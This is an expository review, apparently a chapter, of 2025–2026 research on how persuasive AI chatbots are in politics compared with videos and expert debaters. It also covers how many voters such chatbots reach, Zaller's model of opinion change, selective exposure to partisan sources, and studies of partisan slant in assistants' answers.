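A 9-point shift on a rating scale is hard to judge without knowing what a campaign could achieve by other means. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made this comparison in two experiments with 19,145 participants, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In August 2025 they randomly assigned some people to watch a 30-to-60-second campaign video and others to talk with a chatbot. The video and the chatbot both argued that immigrants in the country illegally should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A placebo group watched an unrelated video.

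The chatbots raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the campaign video raised it by 13.5. Both figures include people who began undecided, not only opponents who changed their minds.

The team planned the same comparison for an argument against raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. They instead used a figure from their earlier study, in which chatbots had been only as persuasive as advertisements, and adjusted it for differences between the two samples. This gave 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots. The immigration result is more reliable because its groups came from the same random assignment.

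The immigration video was itself far more effective than the presidential advertisements that Coppock's team tested. People have weaker views on college tuition for a particular group than on a presidential candidate, so we would expect any message about tuition to move them further. The chatbots could also say more. They wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, while a speaker at an ordinary pace says about 150 words a minute. The experiment shows that a conversation can outperform a typical advertisement, but not that it would outperform a video or article of the same length.

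Chen and colleagues tested seven models. In August, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 generally the least, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in between. In November they repeated the experiment with Grok 4 and three newer models, this time having the models argue against whatever view each participant held. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 16.7% of participants, GPT-5 14.5%, Gemini 3 13.6% and Grok 4 10.7%. The order was the same on immigration, but the estimates were much less precise.

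They also copied the fact-and-evidence instruction from the 2025 British experiments and found no overall benefit. In November, the instruction raised Claude's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok's from 10.4 to 13.7, but it cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0, and Gemini's fell slightly. GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the instruction in August. An AI analysis of 4,790 conversations found no association between persuasion and the use of sources and numbers. Persuasion was most strongly associated with suggesting an action, such as signing a petition. However, a chatbot may make such suggestions mostly to people it has already persuaded, so the suggestion could be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

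These results weaken the case for a particular instruction more than the case for information. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims, whereas Chen and colleagues rated the prominence of sources and numbers on a scale from 1 to 5. A conversation with one well-sourced statistic and one with twenty unsourced facts could therefore score very differently on the two measures. Still, GPT-5's effect fell by almost half when it relied more on evidence, which is hard to explain if facts alone account for persuasion.

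### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Skilled people might persuade better than a short video. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) recruited several kinds of persuader to argue for ten British policy positions in typed conversations. The people they tried to persuade were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The researchers compared those who talked to each kind of persuader with people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

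| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 10 |
| AI without limits | about 13 |

The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Afterwards, 43 returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They narrowed the gap with the AI slightly, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

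The study also found that 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group. Some would have switched to support on a second rating anyway, so the difference of 16.5 percentage points between AI and humans is a better guide to what the AI added. Conversion on this scale would be extraordinary in the older research. But Lazarsfeld's voters were choosing a president, while these participants were judging policies on which many had probably never taken a public stand.

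Most of the effect had worn off when the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI's small remaining effect had lasted through months in which participants would have heard many other political messages. Still, most of the 48% had probably not changed sides permanently.

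In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers were typing, though, and their experience was in talking to people in person. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

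These experiments used models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6), OpenAI (ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and xAI (Grok 4.20). Newer models are now in use, but we can't assume that each will be more persuasive than the last, because post-training affected persuasiveness more than model size did in the earlier British experiments.

### The conversation or the facts?

The AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly. Elite debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. To see whether this explained the AI's advantage, the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It was then no more persuasive than the coached debaters, even though its conversations had as many exchanges as before. Participants said they had learned less from the limited AI and its arguments were weaker. Their ratings of how well it understood them also fell, but only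 about half as much.

With the limits, the AI made an average of about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups of humans and versions of the AI, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group or version was. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could almost never tell when a persuader's claims were false. Together, these findings are worrying because they mean audiences give a persuader little reason to be careful.

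The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' average by 54%, or about 1.6 claims, which implies that they made fewer than five per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as an AI that made 12. Either their claims were better chosen or something else about their conversations helped. The experiment also cannot show whether the AI's speed, the length of its messages or the number of its claims mattered most, because the limits on the AI changed all three at once.

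Evidence that interaction itself helps comes mainly from the 2025 British experiments, in which some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o (a difference of 2.9 points) and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5 (3.6 points). The message alone therefore moved people by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The remaining third may be due to the amount of text rather than interaction, because a chatbot replying seven times would usually write far more than 200 words.

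A fairer test would give both groups the same information. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, an experiment with 5,432 registered American voters just before the 2024 election. They tried to refute rumours about voting by non-citizens and dead people on the voter rolls before participants read them, a method called prebunking. Chatbots had already reduced belief in conspiracy theories in a 2024 study, but the journal has since issued an expression of concern about inconsistencies in the data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The researchers say the inconsistencies do not change their findings.

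GPT-4o wrote articles rebutting the rumours. Some participants read these articles, and others discussed the same material with a GPT-4o chatbot that followed a script and could answer questions. Control groups read or talked about other voting topics. Everyone then read real articles that made the false claims and rated their agreement with those claims from 0 to 10. Overall, prebunking lowered agreement by 0.32 points, and by 0.20 points when the researchers contacted participants again after the election.

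The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would work better than the article, but in a simple comparison the chatbot lowered agreement by 0.27 points and the article by 0.61. The difference was just short of statistical significance, and only 624 people were assigned to the article format, including its control group, so the article may not really be better. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that conversation makes the same facts more convincing. The chatbot looked better on a broader question, whether people were confident that votes across the country would be counted accurately. It raised confidence by 0.16 points, while the article didn't raise it at all, but that difference could also easily be due to chance.

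About 31% of the people assigned to a chatbot sent it fewer than three messages. Linegar and colleagues rightly kept them in the main analysis, because dropping them would have undone the random assignment. Their disengagement is relevant to an election office deciding what to publish, and an article is cheaper and seems to work at least as well against specific rumours. But it makes the comparison between chatbot and article less useful for explaining persuasion, because many people in the chatbot group barely had a conversation. The chatbot also had to keep to its script, while the chatbots in the British experiments could pursue whatever argument seemed promising.

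Interaction may matter mainly because it gets people to take in more information. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per message, or nearly 2,000 words in a typical conversation about a single policy. Few people would choose to read an essay that long on college tuition or voter rolls, but many of these participants kept replying when they could have stopped.

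## How many people does a persuasive chatbot reach?

A chatbot can be highly persuasive and still change few votes. Researchers recruited and paid the participants in the persuasion experiments, but a campaign has to find voters who will talk to its chatbot without being paid. In two cases from 2026, only about one in a hundred of the people contacted did. Many more people take political questions to an AI assistant on their own, but most of them want something explained or drafted.

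### Receiving a message and accepting it

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller divides persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then accept it. The chance that the message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once they have received it.

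People who follow politics closely are more likely to receive political messages but less likely to be persuaded by them. Zaller writes, in a passage that MIT OpenCourseWare reproduces, that people resist arguments that conflict with their political views "only to the extent that they possess" the knowledge to recognise the conflict. For example, a Republican who follows politics knows that a particular argument about taxes comes from Democrats, and discounts it. A Republican who ignores politics might accept the same argument but seldom hears it.

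Suppose people who ignore politics have a 10% chance of receiving a message and, if they receive it, a 60% chance of accepting it. The message then persuades 6% of them. If the chances are 50% and 40% for people who pay some attention to politics, it persuades 20% of that group, and if they are 90% and 10% for people who follow politics closely, it persuades 9%. In this hypothetical example, the message persuades the largest share of the middle group, although people who ignore politics are the most likely to accept a message they receive.

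An experiment that pays people to talk with a chatbot raises everyone's chance of receiving the message to nearly 100%. With the same figures, it would change the minds of 60% of people who ignore politics, ten times as many as before, but only 10% of those who follow it closely. Such experiments are therefore likely to overstate what a chatbot can do in a campaign, especially among people who ignore politics.

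The most persuadable group also depends on the campaign. According to adambrown.info's summary of Zaller's *The nature and origins of mass opinion*, the least attentive people change their opinions most in a presidential election, because it produces so many messages that some reach even them. In a contested House race, moderately attentive people change most. People who follow politics closely can be the most open to persuasion early in a primary, when party loyalty gives them little reason to resist. Taylor, the Los Angeles primary voter, was in a similar position.

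Markus Prior found that many viewers gave up the news once cable offered an alternative, which is another reason to expect that chatbots will miss people who are uninterested in politics. An assistant has no schedule, so someone who asks it only about recipes and spreadsheets may never read about politics there. The people a chatbot could most easily persuade are probably the least likely to start a political conversation with one.

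### What a conversation costs

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the cost of both of Zaller's steps. They began with two experiments on 10,417 people from Prolific, an online survey panel. In the first, some participants chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about in-state college tuition for immigrants in the country illegally. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described students who could not afford college because of their immigration status. A placebo group watched an unrelated video.

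On a five-point scale of support for such policies, the chatbot moved people by 0.36 points and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. Each raised the share of people who supported in-state tuition by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points after five weeks. It made no difference whether the chatbot presented itself as a human or an AI.

The second experiment compared a newer model with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three policy issues. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the advertisements, although later models have done better.

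The team then estimated the cost of persuading one person outside a survey, dividing the cost of reaching someone by the effect on those reached. They bought ads on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, inviting people to talk with a chatbot. In one version, they also offered people a dollar to do it.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per person persuaded |
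|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the third column. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain if people saw it as a YouTube ad. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The team used 1%, reasoning that real campaigns usually have very small effects and experts tend to be overconfident. They assumed that the chatbot would keep 100% of its effect. They acknowledge that this may favor the chatbot, since people who came through Meta seemed less willing to engage, or less persuadable, than the survey participants.

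A conversation cost between 48 and 74 times as much as a view of the advertisement. If the two are equally persuasive in a survey, the chatbot is cheaper per person persuaded only if it keeps at least 48 times as much of its effect in real life as the advertisement does. The advertisement is therefore cheaper whenever it keeps more than about 2% of its survey effect, even if the chatbot keeps all of its own. If the chatbot were 50% more persuasive than the advertisement, roughly the advantage that later models had on the tuition question, that threshold would rise only to about 3%. If the advertisement kept 14% of its effect, the experts' median estimate, it would cost about $7 per person persuaded, which no chatbot in the table could match.

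The comparison has two further problems. The $50 per thousand views is the price of an ordinary ad that viewers cannot skip, but the 5-point effect comes from the three-minute video. And a "persuaded voter" here is someone who supports a tuition policy five weeks later, which is different from voting for a candidate.

Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering a dollar, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages, or about one in 113. The team calculated that showing this advertisement to 130 million Americans would persuade 57,000 of them, and that a month of YouTube video advertising to 42 million would persuade 21,000. The chatbot would therefore persuade about 440 people per million who see the advertisement, and the video about 500, even though the team assumed that the chatbot was a hundred times as effective per person. A campaign would probably do worse than the Meta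 figure, because people respond more readily to a university than to a campaign.

The following illustration, with invented figures for a state of one million voters, separates reach from effect.

| Method | Voters reached | Net votes gained per 100 reached | Net votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement that most voters see | 800,000 | 0.05 | 400 |
| Chatbot that few voters talk to | 8,000 | 5 | 400 |
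| Chatbot twice as persuasive, same reach | 8,000 | 10 | 800 |
| First chatbot with ten times the reach | 80,000 | 5 | 4,000 |

In their study of expert debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness does, so exposure may matter more for mass persuasion. The conversations in the study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and they think it would be hard to get people to talk that long without paying them.

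### What people ask when nobody recruits them

A campaign's chatbot has to attract an audience, but general assistants already have one. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) examined 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found that politics came up in 3.9% of them. Two language models classified the users' messages, and Zu compared their labels with human judgements of 3,000 messages. The definition of politics was broad, including court rulings, taxes and help with a government form, and the models were more likely to include a borderline message than to miss a political one.

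Most of the political messages were practical. About 65% asked for information or an explanation, 13% for help with writing, and 12% for work on a document, such as a summary or translation. Only 9% expressed an opinion or made an argument. In the largest collection, elections and voting made up 4.8% of political conversations, or about one in 630 conversations overall.

Politics appeared in 3.3% of conversations in WildChat, 3.9% in LMSYS-Chat and 18.7% in ShareChat. WildChat, the largest of the three collections, comes from people who found a free public version of ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their chats. LMSYS-Chat comes from a website for trying out and comparing models, and ShareChat contains conversations that users chose to make public. Because these are shares of conversations in unrepresentative collections, we cannot use them to determine what share of people discuss politics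 with an assistant.

Even a perfect sample of conversations would not show how many people discuss politics with a chatbot. If 3.9% of conversations were political and these were spread evenly across users, someone who had 50 conversations would have an 86% chance of raising politics at least once. If a few enthusiasts asked most of the political questions, the great majority of users would never raise politics.

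Even a small share of chatbot messages can be a large number. Zu cites OpenAI's figure of 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, and one in a thousand of those would be 18 million. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports a much lower estimate. It comes from a study by Evertune, an AI-marketing company, which a Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned. The study estimated that chatbots receive 650,000 political prompts a week. In a Pew survey, 8% of American adults, or about 20 million people, said they sought election information from chatbots. At Evertune's rate, they would need about thirty weeks to ask one question each, so the estimate is either too low or limited to a narrow kind of question.

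Practical questions can still affect opinion. Someone who asks whether a new law changes a benefit may form a view of the law from the answer, and may have no party line to judge it by. Two decades after his book came out, Zaller wrote that it had neglected public opinion that is "not anchored in ideology" and owes little to elites. Campaigns have noticed that they can reach people through chatbots' answers. In the Evertune study, chatbots repeatedly cited the issue pages of Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, because the pages were detailed and clearly labelled. A voter who asks a chatbot about Ossoff's policies may read his campaign's material without agreeing to talk to the campaign.

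### Do assistants set the agenda or follow it?

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, and later Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder, studied agenda-setting in news media, where editors chose the topics. Users usually choose what to discuss with an assistant. If they mostly ask about events they already know about, assistants will have less power over the agenda than television had.

To test part of this idea, Zu compared WildChat conversations from just before and just after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 presidential election on 6 November. The share that touched on politics rose by 3.9 percentage points in the United States (the match with the overall 3.9% is a coincidence) and by 1.0 point elsewhere. The American rise was large given that only 2.3% of the collection's North American conversations were political, but its size depends on which conversations count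 as political.

The content of Americans' political conversations also changed. The share in which users took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4. Neither share changed detectably outside the United States. Americans also took positions more often in political conversations that were not about the election, so an influx of election questions cannot explain the whole change.

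The timing of the effects is not exact. They also appear if Zu moves the cutoff six hours earlier, when many people could already tell from the returns who was likely to win. The figures also don't show that individual users became more opinionated, because people with stronger opinions may have been more likely to open a chat that day.

The order is clear here, unlike in McCombs and Shaw's survey, because the result came before the questions. But Zu did not measure news coverage or which issues users thought most important, so the study tests only whether events bring topics into conversations. Events also explain the sudden rise better than they explain everyday use. Government services accounted for almost four times as many WildChat conversations as elections did, and people usually ask about a form because an agency sent them a letter, which has little to do with the headlines.

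An assistant might still influence which considerations people use, as Iyengar and Kinder's altered newscasts did. For example, its answer to a question about a candidate could begin with the economy or with immigration. Zu analysed what users wrote but not the replies, so this possibility remains untested.

### Old habits and new outreach

In a 2024 survey cited in *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on AI and elections, 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan, Jennifer Pan, Alexandra Siegel and Yamil Velez think such fears are exaggerated. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), they argue that AI will mostly reinforce existing patterns of exposure and behaviour. They expect that most people will still consume little political news and that lasting changes in opinion will remain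 hard to produce at scale.

Zu's evidence on practical requests fits this view, because many of those users might otherwise have used a search engine. A British study, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), suggests that people can switch from search to chatbots without believing more political misinformation. If chatbots mainly replace search, the audience for politics will hardly grow.

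But people now use assistants for so many purposes that politics may come up while they are doing something else. In WildChat, politics appeared in 2.6% of conversations with a single user message and in 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Some of these users may have drifted into politics from another subject, much as television viewers once sat through the news while waiting for a comedy. Political tasks may also take more messages, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

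Campaigns can also start the conversation. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts texted voters it had identified as undecided, offering to answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. An AI system made by the company Convos handled the replies. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group said it had texted more than 1.1 million people and over 10,000 had responded, or about 0.9%.

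If each of those 10,000 people had a proper conversation that worked as well as the paid ones in the election experiments, Taylor would gain 200 votes from a shift of 2 percentage points, as in the United States, or 1,000 from a shift of 10 points, as in Canada and Poland. The larger figure is conceivable in a judicial race, where many voters know little about the candidates. But even 1,000 votes could decide only a very close election, and Taylor won easily. Both figures are optimistic, because some people reply to campaign texts only to opt out.

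Another vendor reports similar figures. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) quotes a partner at Vector Political as saying that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. He also said that 5% to 10% of people respond, and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. If so, between 0.5% and 2% of recipients exchange that many. Vendors have an interest in reporting high numbers, so the true rates are unlikely to be much higher.

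Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that number. Its co-founder Tom Carroll told Deseret News (2026) that anyone who receives a text can write back at any time for the rest of the campaign, so an early count may miss some conversations. But sending more texts may not bring proportionally more replies. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told Javaid that political texts worked until campaigns overused them, and doubted that AI should "rescue channels that people already hate".

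The gains may be greatest for campaigns that could not otherwise talk to many voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, who disliked AI but used it to text voters. Such candidates fit one of the exceptions that Nyhan and colleagues allow. The researchers expect AI to matter most where it lets people with few resources produce material and monitor others, and where governments use their control over AI development to build in their preferred accounts of events.

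### When both sides have a chatbot

If two campaigns have equally persuasive chatbots and reach the same number of similar people, their effects on the result should roughly cancel. If each chatbot talks with 10,000 people and gains 5 votes per 100, each side gains 500 votes. If one side reaches 15,000 people instead, it gains 750 votes and comes out 250 ahead. As long as neither side has a much better model, the advantage would go to the campaign that gets more people to reply.

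The two audiences will probably differ, though, because people are more likely to answer a text from a candidate they already like. Zaller's *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991) presents an earlier version of the two-step model, in which citizens face two opposing flows of messages. *The RAS Model*, a paper testing Zaller's theory, explains that he predicted opinion would divide further along party lines when two campaigns are intense and equally visible. The divide would grow most among attentive people, who receive both sides' messages but accept mainly their own side's. Two chatbots that each talk mostly to their own supporters could therefore leave the result unchanged and the two sides further apart. Defend Our Courts tried to reach beyond its own supporters by texting voters it had classed as undecided.

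It is less clear what happens when one person hears from opposing chatbots, because nobody in the experiments described so far talked with both about the same question. The nearest case is the experiment on election rumours, in which a conversation still had a small effect after people read articles making the opposite case.

One party could gain an advantage by adopting the tools first. Vendors and strategists told Javaid that Republicans had adopted them faster than Democrats, partly because Democratic voters worry more about AI's energy use and its effect on jobs. But the Wisconsin group and Parsi were both on the Democratic side, and a service that any campaign can buy is unlikely to favour one party for long.

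Equal access would still leave some power with the companies that build the models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A campaign whose position was refused could run an open model itself, but it would still have to find people willing to talk to the model.

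## Do people choose an assistant that agrees with them?

When researchers offer people a liberal and a conservative chatbot, most partisans pick the one that matches their politics, much as they do with news outlets. Outside experiments, few people seem to choose an assistant this way. Most political questions go to ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't market to either side, and two assistants with a conservative image often give liberal arguments. Users can also get answers they agree with from a neutral assistant by asking one-sided questions, but there is little evidence that many people do.

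### Friendly outlets and mixed diets

A conservative who reads a conservative newspaper may choose it for its politics or for its sports pages. To separate these motives, Shanto Iyengar and Kyu Hahn (2009) showed Americans the same headlines and randomly varied which news organisation was named as the source. Republicans preferred stories labelled Fox News and avoided those labelled CNN or NPR, the public radio network. Democrats avoided Fox and divided their choices between CNN and NPR. The labels had some influence even on which travel and sports stories people chose.

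Natalie Stroud found a similar pattern in a large survey from the 2004 presidential campaign. About 64% of conservative Republicans used at least one conservative outlet, compared with 26% of liberal Democrats. But about 43% of those conservative Republicans also used at least one liberal outlet, so preferring sources they agreed with did not keep them from hearing the other side.

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2011) measured how much conservatives and liberals differed in the news sites they visited online. For each site, they calculated what share of its politically committed visitors were conservative. They averaged that share across the sites conservatives visited and, separately, across the sites liberals visited. The difference between the two averages is zero if both groups read the same sites equally often, and 100 points if they have no sites in common. In 2009 the average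 was 60.6% for conservatives and 53.1% for liberals, a difference of 7.5 points. When the same measure was applied to the people with whom Americans discussed politics, the difference was about 39 points. Most online readers used large sites with mixed audiences, and those who visited partisan sites usually visited others too.

This measure describes a site's audience rather than its content, and it may not hold for television. PolitiFact reports that David Broockman and David Rothschild found television news diets more partisan and more persistent than online ones.

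### Fox viewers who watched CNN

Selective exposure matters most if people would learn something from the sources they avoid. Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested this with Fox News viewers in 2020. According to Columbia Journalism Review (2022), they looked for registered voters who watched Fox for at least 500 minutes a month and CNN for less than 30. The roughly 800 people they chose reported watching an average of 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% were Republicans. The researchers paid more than 300 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead during September, and quizzed them on what they had seen. This group watched nearly six hours of CNN a week.

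Compared with viewers who had not switched, those who had were 5 percentage points more likely to believe that people suffer from long Covid and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They were also 13 points less likely to agree that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot more police if Joe Biden won. Their opinions of Donald Trump and other Republicans shifted less than their beliefs about events.

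Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, describes the researchers' explanation, which they call partisan coverage filtering. A network reports the facts that help its side and leaves out those that hurt it, so its viewers can be misinformed without hearing anything false. Fox viewers had avoided CNN, but once they watched it, they did not reject what it reported.

Once the payments stopped, most participants returned to their usual viewing, and most of the differences had faded by a later survey. The experiment may understate the effect of a complete switch, because the researchers did not tell anyone to give up Fox and some people recorded it to watch later. If assistants split into liberal and conservative products that presented different facts, habit could similarly keep users of one from switching to the other.

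### Choosing between two bots

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two assistants with opposing political leanings from one model, GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning news outlets and was told to express left-leaning principles, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Both also had to cite independent fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then questioned an assistant about each headline and rated it again.

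In the first study, 412 Americans used both bots in random order. In the second, another 293 chose one after seeing examples of the outlets each would consult, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other.

| Participants | Chose the left-leaning bot | Chose the right-leaning bot |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Moderates | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Conservatives | 35.8% | 64.2% |

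Most partisans picked the bot that matched their politics, but more than a third of conservatives did not. Because the menu named news outlets, participants may have been choosing between The Guardian and Breitbart more than between two AI products. That could also explain the moderates' choice, since they may have trusted the first list of outlets more.

A bot with politics closer to the participant's was hardly better at correcting beliefs. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by about one point and lowered trust in false ones by about 0.8. Political distance between the participant and the bot made no detectable difference for false headlines. For true headlines that favoured the other side, however, the first study found that a bot seen as politically distant raised trust less than one seen as closer.

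The right-leaning bot also labelled fewer true headlines correctly (80% to 86%) than the left-leaning one did (88% to 91%). When either bot wrongly rejected a true headline, participants' trust in that headline fell by about a point, so they followed the bot's errors about as readily as its good advice. The conservatives who chose a like-minded bot therefore risked being misled somewhat more often, even though they would have accepted most corrections from the other one.

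### AI as a neutral alternative

People who distrust hostile news outlets might turn to AI because they think a machine has no politics. *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,011 Americans. Each participant saw five pairs of invented Facebook posts, which randomly varied in source, author, topic, slant and number of likes. The sources were Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News and a fictitious outlet called "AI News", which supposedly published stories without human involvement. Half the participants picked the more trustworthy post in each pair, and half picked the one they would rather read.

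If the source made no difference, people would pick a post from each source about 50% of the time. They trusted posts from like-minded outlets 64% of the time, posts from AI News 41% and posts from opposing outlets 40%. They chose to read them 58%, 45% and 42% of the time, and the gap between AI News and opposing outlets was not statistically significant. Even people who generally trusted AI rated AI News no better than the opposing side's outlets. The pattern was the same for abortion and immigration as for the less divisive topics of veterans and infrastructure.

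This is good evidence that an "AI" label puts people off a news story. It's weaker evidence about assistants, because a person who doesn't want news written by AI may still ask ChatGPT to explain a ballot measure. Participants could also choose among familiar news brands, whereas someone who opens a chatbot has already chosen AI.

People in the experiment preferred like-minded sources, but they found neutral headlines about as trustworthy as headlines favouring their own party. This suggests that partisans may not want only agreement.

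### A preference for neutral answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 language models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of the answers, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw one in seven of the eight companies' models. People rated OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning and Google's as the least slanted. Models from Elon Musk's company, xAI, were rated the second most left-leaning, although Musk promotes its assistant, Grok, as an alternative to "woke" AI.

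Partisans preferred unslanted answers to ones slanted toward their own side. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall explains that Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than the other groups did, but both, like independents, rated unslanted answers much higher than slanted ones.

These ratings are somewhat circular, because a reader who agrees with an answer may call it both unslanted and good. In that case, "neutral" partly means "agrees with me". The researchers then instructed models to take a neutral stance, which helps with this problem. People found the resulting answers both less biased and better. These answers mentioned uncertainty more often and gave arguments on both sides. But Republicans became only modestly more interested in using the models, so neutrality may do little to win users.

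The result also seems to conflict with the finding by Sharma, Tong and colleagues that people comparing two answers often choose the one that matches the user's beliefs. The difference may arise because Westwood, Grimmer and Hall used questions that did not reveal the user's opinion, such as whether to keep the death penalty. People may want to hear the arguments when they ask an open question, but want support when they have just stated an opinion. Hall's team has proposed testing whether people still prefer neutral answers when the question presupposes a political position.

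### Is there a partisan market?

Two assistants stand out as possible choices for conservatives. One is Grok, and the other is Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, which says it built Arya with "Christian values and conservative principles". Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested both for The Washington Post, along with four other models, using the questions from the Westwood study. The models had to answer in 30 words or fewer, and a reporter recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives the full breakdown:

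| Model | Only left-leaning | Both sides | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

A conservative who chose Arya to avoid liberal arguments would still have encountered them. Grok is a less clear case. Its percentages correspond to about 12 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning answers out of 30, so its overall lean depended on two questions. Grok was fairly balanced across the set, but most of its answers gave only one side. Gemini usually gave both sides in the same answer, which is closer to what people in the Westwood study said they wanted.

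The 30-word limit probably exaggerated how one-sided the models are. An Anthropic spokesperson told Schaul that Claude usually has more room to add context, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. Rerunning the test on OpenAI's model without the limit produced noticeably fewer one-sided answers. But the limit does not explain why Arya leaned left, since a conservative argument would have fit in 30 words just as easily.

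Companies may find it hard to give a model a consistent ideology. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok was trained on much the same data as its rivals, or even on their outputs. But Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, matching Musk's, which The Decoder interprets as a sign of deliberate intervention. An earlier New York Times test, described by FlowingData (2025), found that updates up to July 2025 had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, but to the left on about a third.

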